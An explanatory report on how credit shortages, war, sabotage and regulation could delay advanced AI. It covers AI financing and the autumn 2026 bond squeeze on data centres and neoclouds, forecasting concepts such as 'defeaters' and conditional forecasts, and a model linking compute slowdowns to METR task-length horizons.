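# How funding shortages, conflict and politics could delay advanced AI

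## What it takes to build advanced AI, and what can delay it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as writing, programming and proving theorems. The most capable systems today are large neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Companies have improved them partly through better methods and partly by spending more on chips, the buildings and electricity that chips need, and researchers. A technology this expensive depends on many suppliers and permissions. Even when the technology works, banks can stop lending, a war can close a factory, a county can refuse a building permit and a legislature can ban a training run. Forecasters differ widely in how they treat the delays such events could cause, which are separate from the difficulty of inventing advanced AI.

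*Transformative AI* means AI able to change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though writers set the bar at different heights. *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who forecast AGI by 2027, set a higher bar. In the paraphrase Kannegieter (2024) gives in *AI Timelines and National Security*, AGI would automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Transformative AI differs from AGI in that it depends on how people use a system as well as on what the system can do. A law that kept AI out of hospitals, banks and offices could therefore postpone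 the transformation by years while hardly affecting research, at least until the lost revenue reduced research budgets.

As of October 2026, AI does some work at the level of professional researchers and engineers. Genewein and colleagues collect examples from the year, including OpenAI's reports of a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and of AI-drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They also describe a fairly broad consensus that the standard approach still lacks some of what AGI needs, such as the ability to keep learning after training.

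### From capital to capable models

To build a more capable model, a company first needs money from its own profits, shareholders or lenders. It spends this money on specialised chips, data centres to house and cool them, and power to run them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers have announced for data centres as a bet that computing power will stay important.

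Once installed and connected, the chips provide *compute*, the amount of calculation available for training, testing and running AI models. Buying chips is not enough, because slow memory or slow links between thousands of chips can leave much of the hardware idle until data arrives. Engineers measure the compute of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the safety report.

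Developers use compute to train a model on a vast body of text, and then to train it further on curated data and practice tasks. Genewein and colleagues report that this later stage has begun to match or exceed the original training in compute. Developers use additional compute when the finished model runs, because models do better at mathematics, science and programming when they work through intermediate steps before answering. Researchers also need compute to test ideas. A shortage therefore means smaller training runs, fewer experiments and fewer customers served.

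Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues fold these gains into a single measure, *effective compute*. Hardware improvements have raised the calculation available per dollar by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times a year. Multiplied together:

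1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year. Every factor is uncertain, the errors multiply along with the factors, and one estimate they cite for the algorithmic gain is sixfold. Nobody has a reliable way to convert effective compute into capability. If compute grows exponentially, capability would also grow exponentially if the two are proportional, but only steadily if each equal step in capability needs ten times more compute than the last. A one-year delay in compute would therefore not necessarily delay capability by a year.

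Advanced AI also requires data and people. In August 2024 Kannegieter pointed out that developers could lose access to training data if the courts decided, in copyright suits such as those from the *New York Times* and Getty Images, that training was not fair use. Most of his other obstacles were doubts about what the models could learn to do, and the results of 2026 have made many of those doubts out of date, but better models would not remove a legal restriction on data. Research usually takes more people as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI systems become as capable as human researchers, a company could get a similar increase within hours or weeks by running about 20 times more copies. Skilled labour would then depend on compute, so anyone who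 could cut off the compute could stop much of the research.

Paying customers also supply part of the capital for the next round of scaling. How long companies can afford to continue depends on returns that are hard to predict.

### Withholding, destroying, forbidding

An outside obstacle can cut off an input to this chain. Lenders may refuse to finance a data centre, or a government may impose export controls, which limit the sale of chips and chip-making tools to other countries. The credit squeeze of autumn 2026 has made the first of these a real danger. Such obstacles rarely stop everyone, because capital crosses borders, buyers look for other suppliers, and scarcity gives researchers a reason to get more out of the hardware they have.

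War, natural disaster or sabotage by another state can destroy an input needed to build advanced AI. A wrecked chip factory takes years to replace. Knowledge is much harder to destroy, because algorithms exist in thousands of copies and the people who wrote them remember how they work. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the idea that states will refrain from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it.

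A moratorium (a temporary official ban), a treaty or a company's own decision to pause can also delay advanced AI by idling chips and researchers. This is the easiest of these obstacles to reverse because the chips and researchers remain in place. If factories kept making chips and researchers kept improving algorithms during a ban on large training runs, developers would resume with more hardware and better methods than they had when they stopped, and would recover part of the lost time.

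The developer's situation is what matters here, regardless of which policy instrument causes it. Export controls are laws, for example, but their effect on a laboratory in the target country is a shortage of chips.

### A pause, a slower pace or an end

The same event can cause a short pause, a lasting slowdown or a permanent stop in progress. For example, if a war closes the main chip factories but ends after six months with the buildings intact, developers lose about six months, perhaps less. If the factories burn, chip supply may grow more slowly for years. If the war turns nuclear, the industrial base that advanced chips require may never come back.

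A temporary freeze and a lasting slowdown should be treated separately, because a freeze adds a fixed delay while the delay from a slowdown grows with the amount of compute still needed. Suppose that some level of AI needs 100 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, developers get there in 1.9 years, or 2.4 with a six-month freeze. If there is no freeze but investment in hardware stops growing, the other two factors still multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year, and the wait is 3.1 years. For a level of AI that needs a million times today's effective compute, the freeze still adds six months, but the slowdown adds three and a half years (9.2 years instead of 5.7). The slowdown would probably add more than this, because better algorithms come partly from experiments that need compute themselves.

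If there is even a 5 percent chance that development stops permanently, the average delay is infinite, although the median date may barely move. A forecaster who reports an "expected delay of two years" has left out the possibility of a permanent stop, whether or not they say so.

It is seldom clear in advance how much an obstacle will delay progress. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks, including unsustainable demand for money, chips and energy, and deliberate slowdown through regulation or public backlash. They decline to say which would cause a plateau lasting years and which would only slow progress. They are writing about the step from AGI to superintelligence, but reaching AGI depends on the same inputs. Each bottleneck can also be counteracted. For example, revenue from AI products can pay for more hardware, and rivalry between states can override a slowdown. Bengio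 and colleagues are just as uncertain about the years to 2030, when they say progress could slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

### Defeaters and speed bumps

Philosophers were classifying these obstacles when the AI industry was still small. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examined the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers divided the argument into three steps: there will be human-level AI before long, AI beyond any human soon after, and superintelligence soon after that. He qualified every step with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

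Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. His argument would fail if human intelligence turned out to lie near the upper limit of what is possible, or if each gain in intelligence made the next one smaller, but he treats these cases separately, as structural obstacles. A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that may get in the way. Chalmers excludes that reading in the published paper because it would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

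He then sorts defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Someone who has the ability, enough motivation and reasonably good circumstances will act, so if someone with the ability fails to act, the cause must be their circumstances or motivation. *Situational* defeaters are disasters, such as a global war, and limits on energy, money and other social resources. *Motivational* defeaters are a lack of will or an opposing will. They include disinclination, where people do not want to build advanced AI, and active prevention, where others use legal, financial or military means to stop those who do.

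Most obstacles to AI development fit this scheme, though a lack of money can fit more than one category. A depression that leaves investors with nothing to invest is situational, while a government freezing a laboratory's accounts is active prevention. Chalmers also concedes that the line between having an ability one cannot use and never having had it is blurry, and a laboratory without resources could fall on either side.

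Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely and gave resources only a few sentences. He wrote that there would probably be enough energy for many generations of smarter-than-human machines, and said much the same about finance. That was a reasonable view in 2010, because he took software to be the main bottleneck, and searching for an algorithm doesn't require borrowing money for construction. The present method does, so resource limits deserve more weight now than he gave them, at least until AI earns enough to fund its own development.

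He doubted that anyone could prevent human-level AI indefinitely. He recalled a discussion at West Point, the US military academy, where the consensus was that the US government would not try, because doing so would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first. By that reasoning, fear of a rival can lead a government to fund AI it might otherwise have blocked. Genewein and colleagues still find the argument strong, and they add that strict rules in one country may push development into countries with weaker oversight. Yet they also think that a large, visible accident could make further scaling politically impossible while it remained technically and economically feasible. The disagreement is about whether governments would fear the technology more than foreign rivals.

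In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave a shorter list of what they called "speed bumps": an end to Moore's law (the long-running growth in computing power per dollar), the depletion of easy discoveries, societal collapse, and disinclination. The first two are problems with the technology itself. Societal collapse corresponds to Chalmers's disasters, and disinclination covers both active prevention and reluctance. Their metaphor is milder than Chalmers's and implies a temporary slowdown, which fits a recession or a two-year moratorium better than the collapse of a society.

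### Conditional and all-in forecasts

"Absent defeaters" is also an example of a *conditional forecast*, which holds only if a stated assumption is true. An *all-in forecast* accounts for every cause of delay, technical or not.

Imagine a forecaster, Ana, who sees a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2035 provided that no war, financial collapse or ban disrupts the work. She puts the chance of such a disruption at 25 percent, and she thinks that even then AGI would have a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2035. Her all-in forecast is:

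0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50

She could honestly give either 60 or 50 percent as her estimate. If a colleague, Ben, says "50 percent, barring disruption", they may appear to agree, but Ben is more pessimistic about the technology, and his estimate with disruption included would be lower than hers.

Ana's 20 percent is easy to overlook. A disruption counts as a *derailment* only if it pushes AGI past the stated date, and a short pause in 2028 might not. If she had assumed that every disruption was a derailment, her answer would have been 45 percent. Forecasters who multiply in a separate probability for each obstacle, as Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did in 2023, have to make this judgement each time.

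Extrapolations are also conditional forecasts. Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade if the trends of the last decade held, and they state that condition. When a forecaster doesn't state it, readers have to add it themselves, because a trend line fitted to years without a war over chip factories or a ban on large training runs contains almost no information about either.

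## How AI development is financed and how the money could run short

At first, large technology companies paid for most investment in AI hardware out of their own earnings. They now borrow as well, as do younger companies without comparable earnings, according to *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, a Reuters analysis of 2 December 2026 carried by CNA. In autumn 2026, investors began to charge some of these borrowers far more than others.

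### Where the money comes from

*Capital expenditure* is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. The biggest spenders are the *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. They pay for as much as they can from *operating cash*, the money left from sales after running costs. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. That was $31.8 billion more than their combined operating cash. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. The other four drew on reserves or raised money. A profitable company can do this for years without being in trouble, but part of its plans then depends on investors' approval.

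A company never has to repay the money it raises by selling shares. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. About $79 billion went to the company and the rest to shareholders who were selling. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that SpaceX's June offering eventually reached $85.7 billion, after its banks used an option to sell extra shares, though Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) calls Anthropic's the largest public offering on record. How much a share sale raises depends on investor sentiment that week, and some companies call off their listings. Firmus, an Australian *neocloud* (a younger company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents out their computing power), withdrew its listing in October, according to a Barron's column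 by Adam Levine in Mint.

A bond is a loan cut into pieces that investors can trade. Rating agencies class the safer bonds as investment grade, and traders call the rest junk or high-yield. CNA reports that by early December companies had issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, including $279 billion from hyperscalers, over two and a half times their bond sales in all of 2025. Data-centre developers and neoclouds had sold $37 billion of junk bonds for American data centres by late October, more than four times the 2025 total, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), a reprint from Forbes.

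In private credit, a borrower negotiates with a few funds or insurers instead of selling debt to the public. Meta financed its Hyperion data centre this way, through a separate vehicle called Beignet. The investment manager Pimco committed $18 billion, and the 25-year bond pays 6.6 percent, about a percentage point more than Meta's own bonds of similar length, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported. Meta checked beforehand with two rating agencies that the arrangement would not hurt its credit rating. But Meta also promised to cover Beignet's outstanding debt if Meta chose not to renew its lease, so fund managers treated Beignet as part of Meta, and Meta's ordinary bonds lost value. Many other developers use 144A bonds, which only large institutions may buy and which developers do not have to register with the US securities regulator. The market for such data-centre bonds barely existed a year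 before Bisnow's *Wall Street Is Funding The AI Build-Out With Bonds* described it.

Neoclouds can also borrow against their chips. If a neocloud stops paying, the lender takes the chips and rents them out or sells them, though probably for much less if a faster generation has arrived. Gorbounov and Amdekar (2026) distinguish neoclouds from companies that own only the building and its power supply, and whose tenants supply the equipment. Junk-rated and unrated companies of both kinds had raised over $107 billion by early May 2026, and the seven largest may need another $400 billion over four years to reach the capacity they have announced.

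Customers sometimes pay for part of a contract in advance, which works like an interest-free loan to the supplier. Prepayment reduces how much a neocloud must borrow, but if the customer is an AI developer funded by investors, the prepayment also comes from investors.

The last source is borrowing against a long lease backed by a strong company. A developer signs a tenant for about 15 years and borrows against the rent. If the tenant is young and unprofitable, lenders want a richer company to guarantee the payments. The Financial Times reported in August on a $15 billion debt package for a site in Hubbard, Texas, that Anthropic will rent with Google's backing. According to 董's *AI基建债成了烫手山芋*, the backing takes effect only when the data centre is finished, so investors carry the risk of delays and cost overruns until then, and bankers expected a junk rating. Broadcom, which designs chips for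 Anthropic, has similarly promised to back Anthropic's leases of chips and equipment.

### How trouble passes from one lender to the next

Suppose an AI developer sells less than it expected and misses a payment to a neocloud. The neocloud then has less money to repay the loans on its chips and to pay rent to its building's owner, who also has loans to repay. Other lenders discover that their loans to different project companies all rely on the same tenant, so they ask for higher rates or stop lending. If a chipmaker or cloud company guaranteed the rent, it has to pay just when its own sales to the developer are falling.

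Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su mapped such obligations in a November 2026 working paper, summarised in Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*. They modelled an expansion in which debt covers nearly 60 percent of the cost and AI raises productivity only a little. Private losses fell by about 30 percent when they stopped missed payments from spreading between the main companies. Most of the losses in their model therefore come from investments that earn too little, and spreading missed payments add to them. They don't estimate how likely the scenario is, and they found that existing projects have substantial equity to absorb losses before lenders suffer.

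Lenders can also lose confidence before anyone misses a payment. In early autumn Oracle told the developer of a data centre in New Mexico that a delay in the power supply was beyond Oracle's control and should excuse or postpone its own obligations. A person familiar with the $18 billion loan said Oracle would owe the rent regardless. But 董 reports in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that a banker thought the notice could lead some banks to demand stricter terms on other projects.

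Banks usually make the first loan, for construction, and expect to sell it on. If insurers and bond funds stop buying, the banks must keep the debt and can lend less to the next project. 董 reports that by August banks had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on sites leased to Oracle.

Guarantees could spread the trouble to even the richest companies. In October, Citadel Securities, a trading firm, warned clients that technology giants might be affected because they back so many projects with their own balance sheets. The firm was not predicting a credit crunch, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026).

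*Circular financing*, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products, makes all of this harder to judge. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven technology companies: $10 billion each to Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion to AMD, $1 billion each to Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron, and $500 million to the chip manufacturer TSMC. All of them sell chips or cloud services, or make components for companies that do. Every step is legal and may be sensible. Anthropic gets computing power, and Nvidia gets shares that could be worth a great deal. But if Nvidia invests $10 billion and Anthropic spends $10 billion on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's reported sales rise although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If Anthropic then failed, Nvidia would lose both a customer and an investment. Some of the $26 billion only fulfils earlier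 promises, and it is unknown how much of the total will return to the investors as orders.

### The squeeze of autumn 2026

A bond's *yield* is the yearly return a buyer gets at today's price. When the price falls, the yield rises. The borrower's payments on the existing bond stay the same, but the yield is a rough guide to the interest rate the borrower would have to pay on a new one.

The first signs that funding could run short came in summer, while demand still looked strong. 鲍 reports in *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍* that on 18 August QTS, a data-centre operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone, sold $3.9 billion of investment-grade bonds for a Microsoft site in Georgia. Investors ordered about six times that amount, but the yield was still 7.228 percent, close to junk levels. Between July and early autumn, developers also sold four junk issues for data centres, all on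 discounted terms, whereas only three of the previous ten had needed a discount. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building for Meta, received 98.5 cents for each dollar it must repay and will pay 7.875 percent interest. Société Générale and two large Japanese banks became more cautious about project loans. 董 adds that no major deal had been withdrawn by then, and quotes a fund manager who thought many companies cared more about speed than borrowing costs.

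In October investors lost confidence in CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud. The company has to pay for chips and data centres before its tenants arrive, as Farrell and Copeland explain in *Weak links start to show in AI borrowing*. Bonds it issued in June at 9.675 percent yielded about 15 percent by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). On 5 November, insurance against a CoreWeave default cost 1,289 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or almost $1.3 million a year for every $10 million insured, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, which cites CNBC. The yield on its 2032 bonds passed 16 percent the next day. By 25 November its 2031 bonds yielded nearly 18 percent.

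Safer borrowers paid more as well. Yields on the best-rated data-centre bonds rose from under 5 percent at the start of the year to near 7 percent on 28 October, according to Bloomberg figures in *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026). Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, thought that issuing new bonds would become much harder at about 8 percent. At least 18 data-centre deals in the junk market had double-digit yields, including a loan of more than $5 billion to the neocloud Volta at about 11 percent. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) connects Volta's borrowing to a project in Norway that Anthropic backs, so having a well-known customer did not get Volta a low rate.

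QTS returned to the market on 26 October to raise $800 million. Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026), a partisan blog post that draws on Bloomberg, says it raised about $300 million in mid-November. Some investors disliked the price, and others already owned as much QTS debt as they could take. Blackstone also refused to offer much higher yields, partly because a high rate on this deal could have made its other borrowing more expensive. Lenders would not supply the full $800 million at the yields Blackstone offered, but they might have done so at higher ones.

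AI is not the only reason borrowing has become more expensive. *Rechenzentrums-Anleihen* (2026) notes that the ten-year US government bond, the usual benchmark for long loans, yielded about 5.08 percent in early December. Nobody lends to a data centre for less than the government pays. Bloomberg's index of investment-grade technology bonds was at about 6 percent in October, 1.4 percentage points higher than a year earlier. Much of the rise from 5 to 7 percent may therefore reflect a general rise in interest rates. But the two causes overlap. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, has said that huge bond sales by technology companies are helping to push government yields up.

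The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, also fell in November. On November 25 the server maker Dell dropped 7.2 percent in early trading, although it had just raised its forecasts for the third time that year. Anthropic's shares were well below their $83 offer price less than a week after its listing, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A company that had waited until December to sell shares would have found investors less willing to buy.

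### What a higher rate does to a data centre

If a data centre cost $10 billion, all of it borrowed, the owner would pay $500 million a year in interest at 5 percent, $700 million at 7 percent and $1.1 billion at 11 percent. If half of revenue were left after electricity, staff and upkeep, the owner would need revenue of twice the interest to cover it, and more if the loan had to be paid off in equal yearly instalments over ten years.

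| Interest rate | Yearly interest | Revenue needed for interest alone | Revenue needed for interest and repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5bn | $1.0bn | $2.6bn |
| 7% | $0.7bn | $1.4bn | $2.8bn |
| 11% | $1.1bn | $2.2bn | $3.4bn |

Raising the interest rate from 5 to 11 percent more than doubles the interest, but it raises the revenue needed to clear the debt by only about 31 percent, because most of each payment at the lower rate repays principal. A data centre with strong demand could survive that. But the owner's profit is usually smaller than the debt, so a higher rate can take most of it. If the project returns 12 percent a year on its cost, the owner keeps $700 million after interest at 5 percent, $500 million at 7 percent and $100 million at 11 percent. One late power connection would wipe out that $100 million. 董 uses the same 12 percent return to explain why some projects were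 close to being unprofitable to build.

A data centre near Richmond, Virginia, has less financial leeway than the imaginary one. Its developers borrowed $1.1 billion in September at 9.25 percent, about 2.7 percentage points more than the average for bonds with the same rating. CoreWeave has rented all 76 megawatts for 15 years, for a total of $2.94 billion, according to 赵, in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*. The rent averages $196 million a year, of which about $100 million would go on interest. The bonds fall due after five years, when the building will have been open for three or four years at most. The developers will almost certainly have to borrow again to repay them, at a rate that will depend on CoreWeave's reputation at the time.

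### Who is squeezed

The *spread* is the part of a yield above that of a safe benchmark, so it leaves out the general rise in interest rates. Reuters compared 110 AI-related bonds that mature between 2029 and 2033 and measured how far their spreads had widened over the three months to early December. These are the figures CNA gives, as medians where there are several bonds:

| Borrower | Rise in spread, basis points |
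|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Black Pearl Compute (data centre leased to Amazon) | 61 |
| All data-centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus (leased to CoreWeave) | 290 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 |

Two data centres that are physically almost identical can be financed at very different interest rates because they have different tenants. Oracle is a hyperscaler by size, but its debt is far larger than the cash it generates, and lenders treat it more like a risky project. In June it said it would issue no more debt in 2026. *KI-Anleihen* (2026) reports that Oracle nevertheless sold $10 billion of bonds on 2 November, at interest rates between 7 and 8.65 percent. It sold another $10 billion in shares at about the same time.

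The neoclouds are in the worst position. Arkady Volozh, who runs the neocloud Nebius, described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed". In September, CoreWeave issued bonds due in 2033 that holders can exchange for shares. By mid-November, they traded at 67 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave's third-quarter interest bill was around $900 million, roughly a quarter of its $3.66 billion revenue.

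Still, CoreWeave has not run out of money. Its interest bill is about 8 percent a year on debts of $47 billion, because older loans keep their old rates. A yield of 17.5 percent would raise its costs only if it took on new unsecured debt, which it plans to avoid through 2027. It expects its next loan, secured by Nvidia chips, to cost between 7 and 7.5 percent and to cover more than 90 percent of the spending it is meant to fund. Lenders are evidently much less worried when they can seize the chips. A neocloud without signed customers would find it harder to borrow.

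The largest companies can still raise very large sums. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond issues worth $67 billion between 29 October and about 6 November. Microsoft sold $25 billion of debt, its first offering since 2017, the day after it reported positive free cash flow (cash left after running costs and capital expenditure). Levine thinks companies are rushing to raise money before it becomes scarce, even those that do not need it yet. If he is right, the record sales are weaker evidence of lenders' confidence than they seem, but they leave the borrowers better protected if borrowing does become difficult.

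### The revenue that has to repay it

Customers eventually have to pay for all this. Gartner, a research firm, has estimated that the industry requires $8.5 trillion in revenue, against forecast spending of $3.6 trillion. Such estimates depend heavily on how long chips stay useful and on profit margins, but small changes in either would not close the gap. Demand is growing very fast, however. Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm whose figures Levine cites, estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on AI services in the first nine months of 2026, up from $33 billion in all of 2025.

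The developers' own figures are hard to compare. In late September the press reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, was about $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors it was approaching $50 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* attributes the higher figure to OpenAI's investors, who had tried to produce a number comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI does not. A person familiar with the matter gave CNBC a similar account of the higher figure, which CNBC had put at $68 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, a developer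 that counts gross sales reports $100, although it receives only $80, which is the amount that should matter to lenders.

Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports from the company's filings that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion on 31 October. The two companies were therefore about level at the end of September if both counted gross sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year, which is consistent with revenue growing this quickly during the quarter. Its costs are less clear. Observer gives $18.8 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, while the figures in Israel National News add up to about $14 billion, perhaps because they cover fewer kinds of expense.

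Anthropic lost only $1.3 billion from operations in those nine months, and its two share sales brought in about $104.8 billion after fees. That money would cover about four years of computing at its recent rate of spending, even without revenue. But its draft prospectus listed more than $500 billion of commitments for computing and infrastructure, which is equal to more than six years of sales at October's rate. Goldman Sachs doesn't expect it to have positive free cash flow for a full year until 2030. The company can meet its commitments if it keeps growing quickly or investors keep funding it generously, and it has some protection against a bad year.

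Professional investors have become doubtful. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52 percent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16 percent wanted companies to spend more, the smallest share since May 2020. Companies that buy AI seem less worried. None of the 180 senior technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budget, but they answered between May and July, before the squeeze.

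Bank of America analysts expect AI-related borrowing to rise by 31 percent in 2027, to $685 billion, and then fall to $531 billion in 2028. That would return borrowing to roughly its level in 2026, when the industry was building faster than ever.

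## How much a funding slowdown would delay AI capabilities

A company that can borrow less usually keeps buying chips, but fewer of them, so its compute grows more slowly. How much this delays AI capabilities depends on how closely they follow compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a rule that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. The rule assumes that neither human nor AI researchers can make up for the missing compute, which is seriously disputed.

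### Task length as a measure of progress

A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and worked out the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours succeeds at about half the tasks that take an expert two hours. Its 80 percent horizon is shorter, because the model has to succeed more often.

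From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a discussion of METR's revised figures for 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The doubling time has therefore fallen from 7.6 months to 3.6.

A delay estimate depends more on the doubling time than on any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in the human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

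Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models are already past the 30-minute mark, so a trend line that includes the easier range may overstate how quickly the next few doublings will come.

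Real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a real research task AI can handle. At 80 percent success, the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. A delay calculated from METR's horizon therefore applies to well-defined software tasks, and AI could take longer to reach the same horizon on ordinary work.

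### From compute to task length

Whitfill and colleagues use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | the 50 percent time horizon, in minutes |
| C | training compute, in FLOP |
| E | compute used for experiments, in FLOP |
| A | algorithmic efficiency, which multiplies training compute |
| F | the function that turns effective training compute into a horizon |
| λ | how strongly experiments speed up algorithmic progress |
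| β | how quickly further improvements become harder to find |
| t | time, in years |

They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve, which rises with more experiments. If β is large, past improvements make new ones harder to find. Economists use the same form of equation for the production of ideas in general. The second equation has no term for researchers because the model treats compute as the only scarce input.

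The *growth rate* of a quantity, written g, is the yearly increase in its natural logarithm. If compute grows fivefold a year, g is ln 5, or about 1.61. At half that rate, about 0.80, compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, since 2.2 × 2.2 is roughly 5.

Taking logarithms of the first equation and differentiating gives:

g(Y) = ε × [g(C) + g(A)]

Here ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1 percent and algorithms stay the same.

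Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

g(A) ∝ E^λ / A^β

If algorithms improve very quickly, the bottom of this fraction outgrows the top and progress slows. If they improve slowly, the top outgrows the bottom and progress speeds up. It settles where both grow equally fast, which is where β × g(A) = λ × g(E), so:

g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

While compute grows as fast as it has recently, getting halfway to this steady state takes only months. The last step is to assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of total research compute, R = C + E. All three then grow at the same rate, and the result is:

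g(Y) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which is possible in this model only if ε is also constant. The horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of compute's. A compute slowdown slows the horizon's growth in two ways, because training runs grow more slowly and researchers can run fewer experiments to find algorithms that might have compensated. Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiple about 0.89. The horizon should therefore grow almost as fast as compute. At OpenAI, the two did grow at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

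They tested the first equation on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so A is fixed while C varies. If ε is constant, the log of the horizon should rise linearly with the log of training compute, with a similar slope for both families. They ran Llama on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

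A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, with an R² of 0.906. This is the share of the variation that the slope explains once each combination of model family and benchmark has its own starting level. The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which is too little for the largest to use its compute efficiently. Counting only the compute that an efficient training run would have needed for the same result raised R² to 0.949.

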